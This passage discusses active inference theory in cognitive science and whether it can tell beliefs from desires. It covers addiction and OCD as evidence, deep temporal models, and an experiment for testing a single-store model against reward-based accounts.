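They also mention two disorders. People addicted to a drug may feel a strong compulsion to take it while expecting no pleasure from it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect. These cases are easy to describe if wanting and expecting are separate, but they are weaker evidence than the reaching experiments, because a supporter of active inference can say that an addicted person has two predictions, one about pleasure and one about her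 own behaviour.

Supporters reply that the brain can adjust the weights differently at different levels, so that some predictions drive action while others follow the evidence. Some newer versions of the theory, called deep temporal models, have separate predictions about states of the world and about what the agent might do. Yon and colleagues would welcome a version that treated these as beliefs and desires, but they point out that it would give up the aim of explaining everything with one kind of state. This seems right, because a theory in which some predictions change with the evidence and others don't still distinguishes beliefs from desires.

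The same choice affects what could distinguish active inference from a reward-based model. If the theory puts no limits on preferred predictions, the exponential formula can reproduce any reward function, so choices among outcomes can't distinguish the two. In many versions, agents also value acts from which they expect to learn something. A player would then sometimes give up points to see a forecast even when nothing it could show would change her decision. But a reward-based model can reproduce this by adding a reward for learning.

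A version with only one store is easier to test, because in such a brain, learning that an outcome is common should make a person act as though she wanted it more. Someone who moved to a rainy town and grew used to getting soaked, for example, would start trying to get soaked. An experimenter could check for this by making one outcome in a game more frequent without changing the points it earns. Sohn and Jazayeri's result already counts against a single store for their timing task, since it suggests that people learn how often things happen separately from how errors are penalized.
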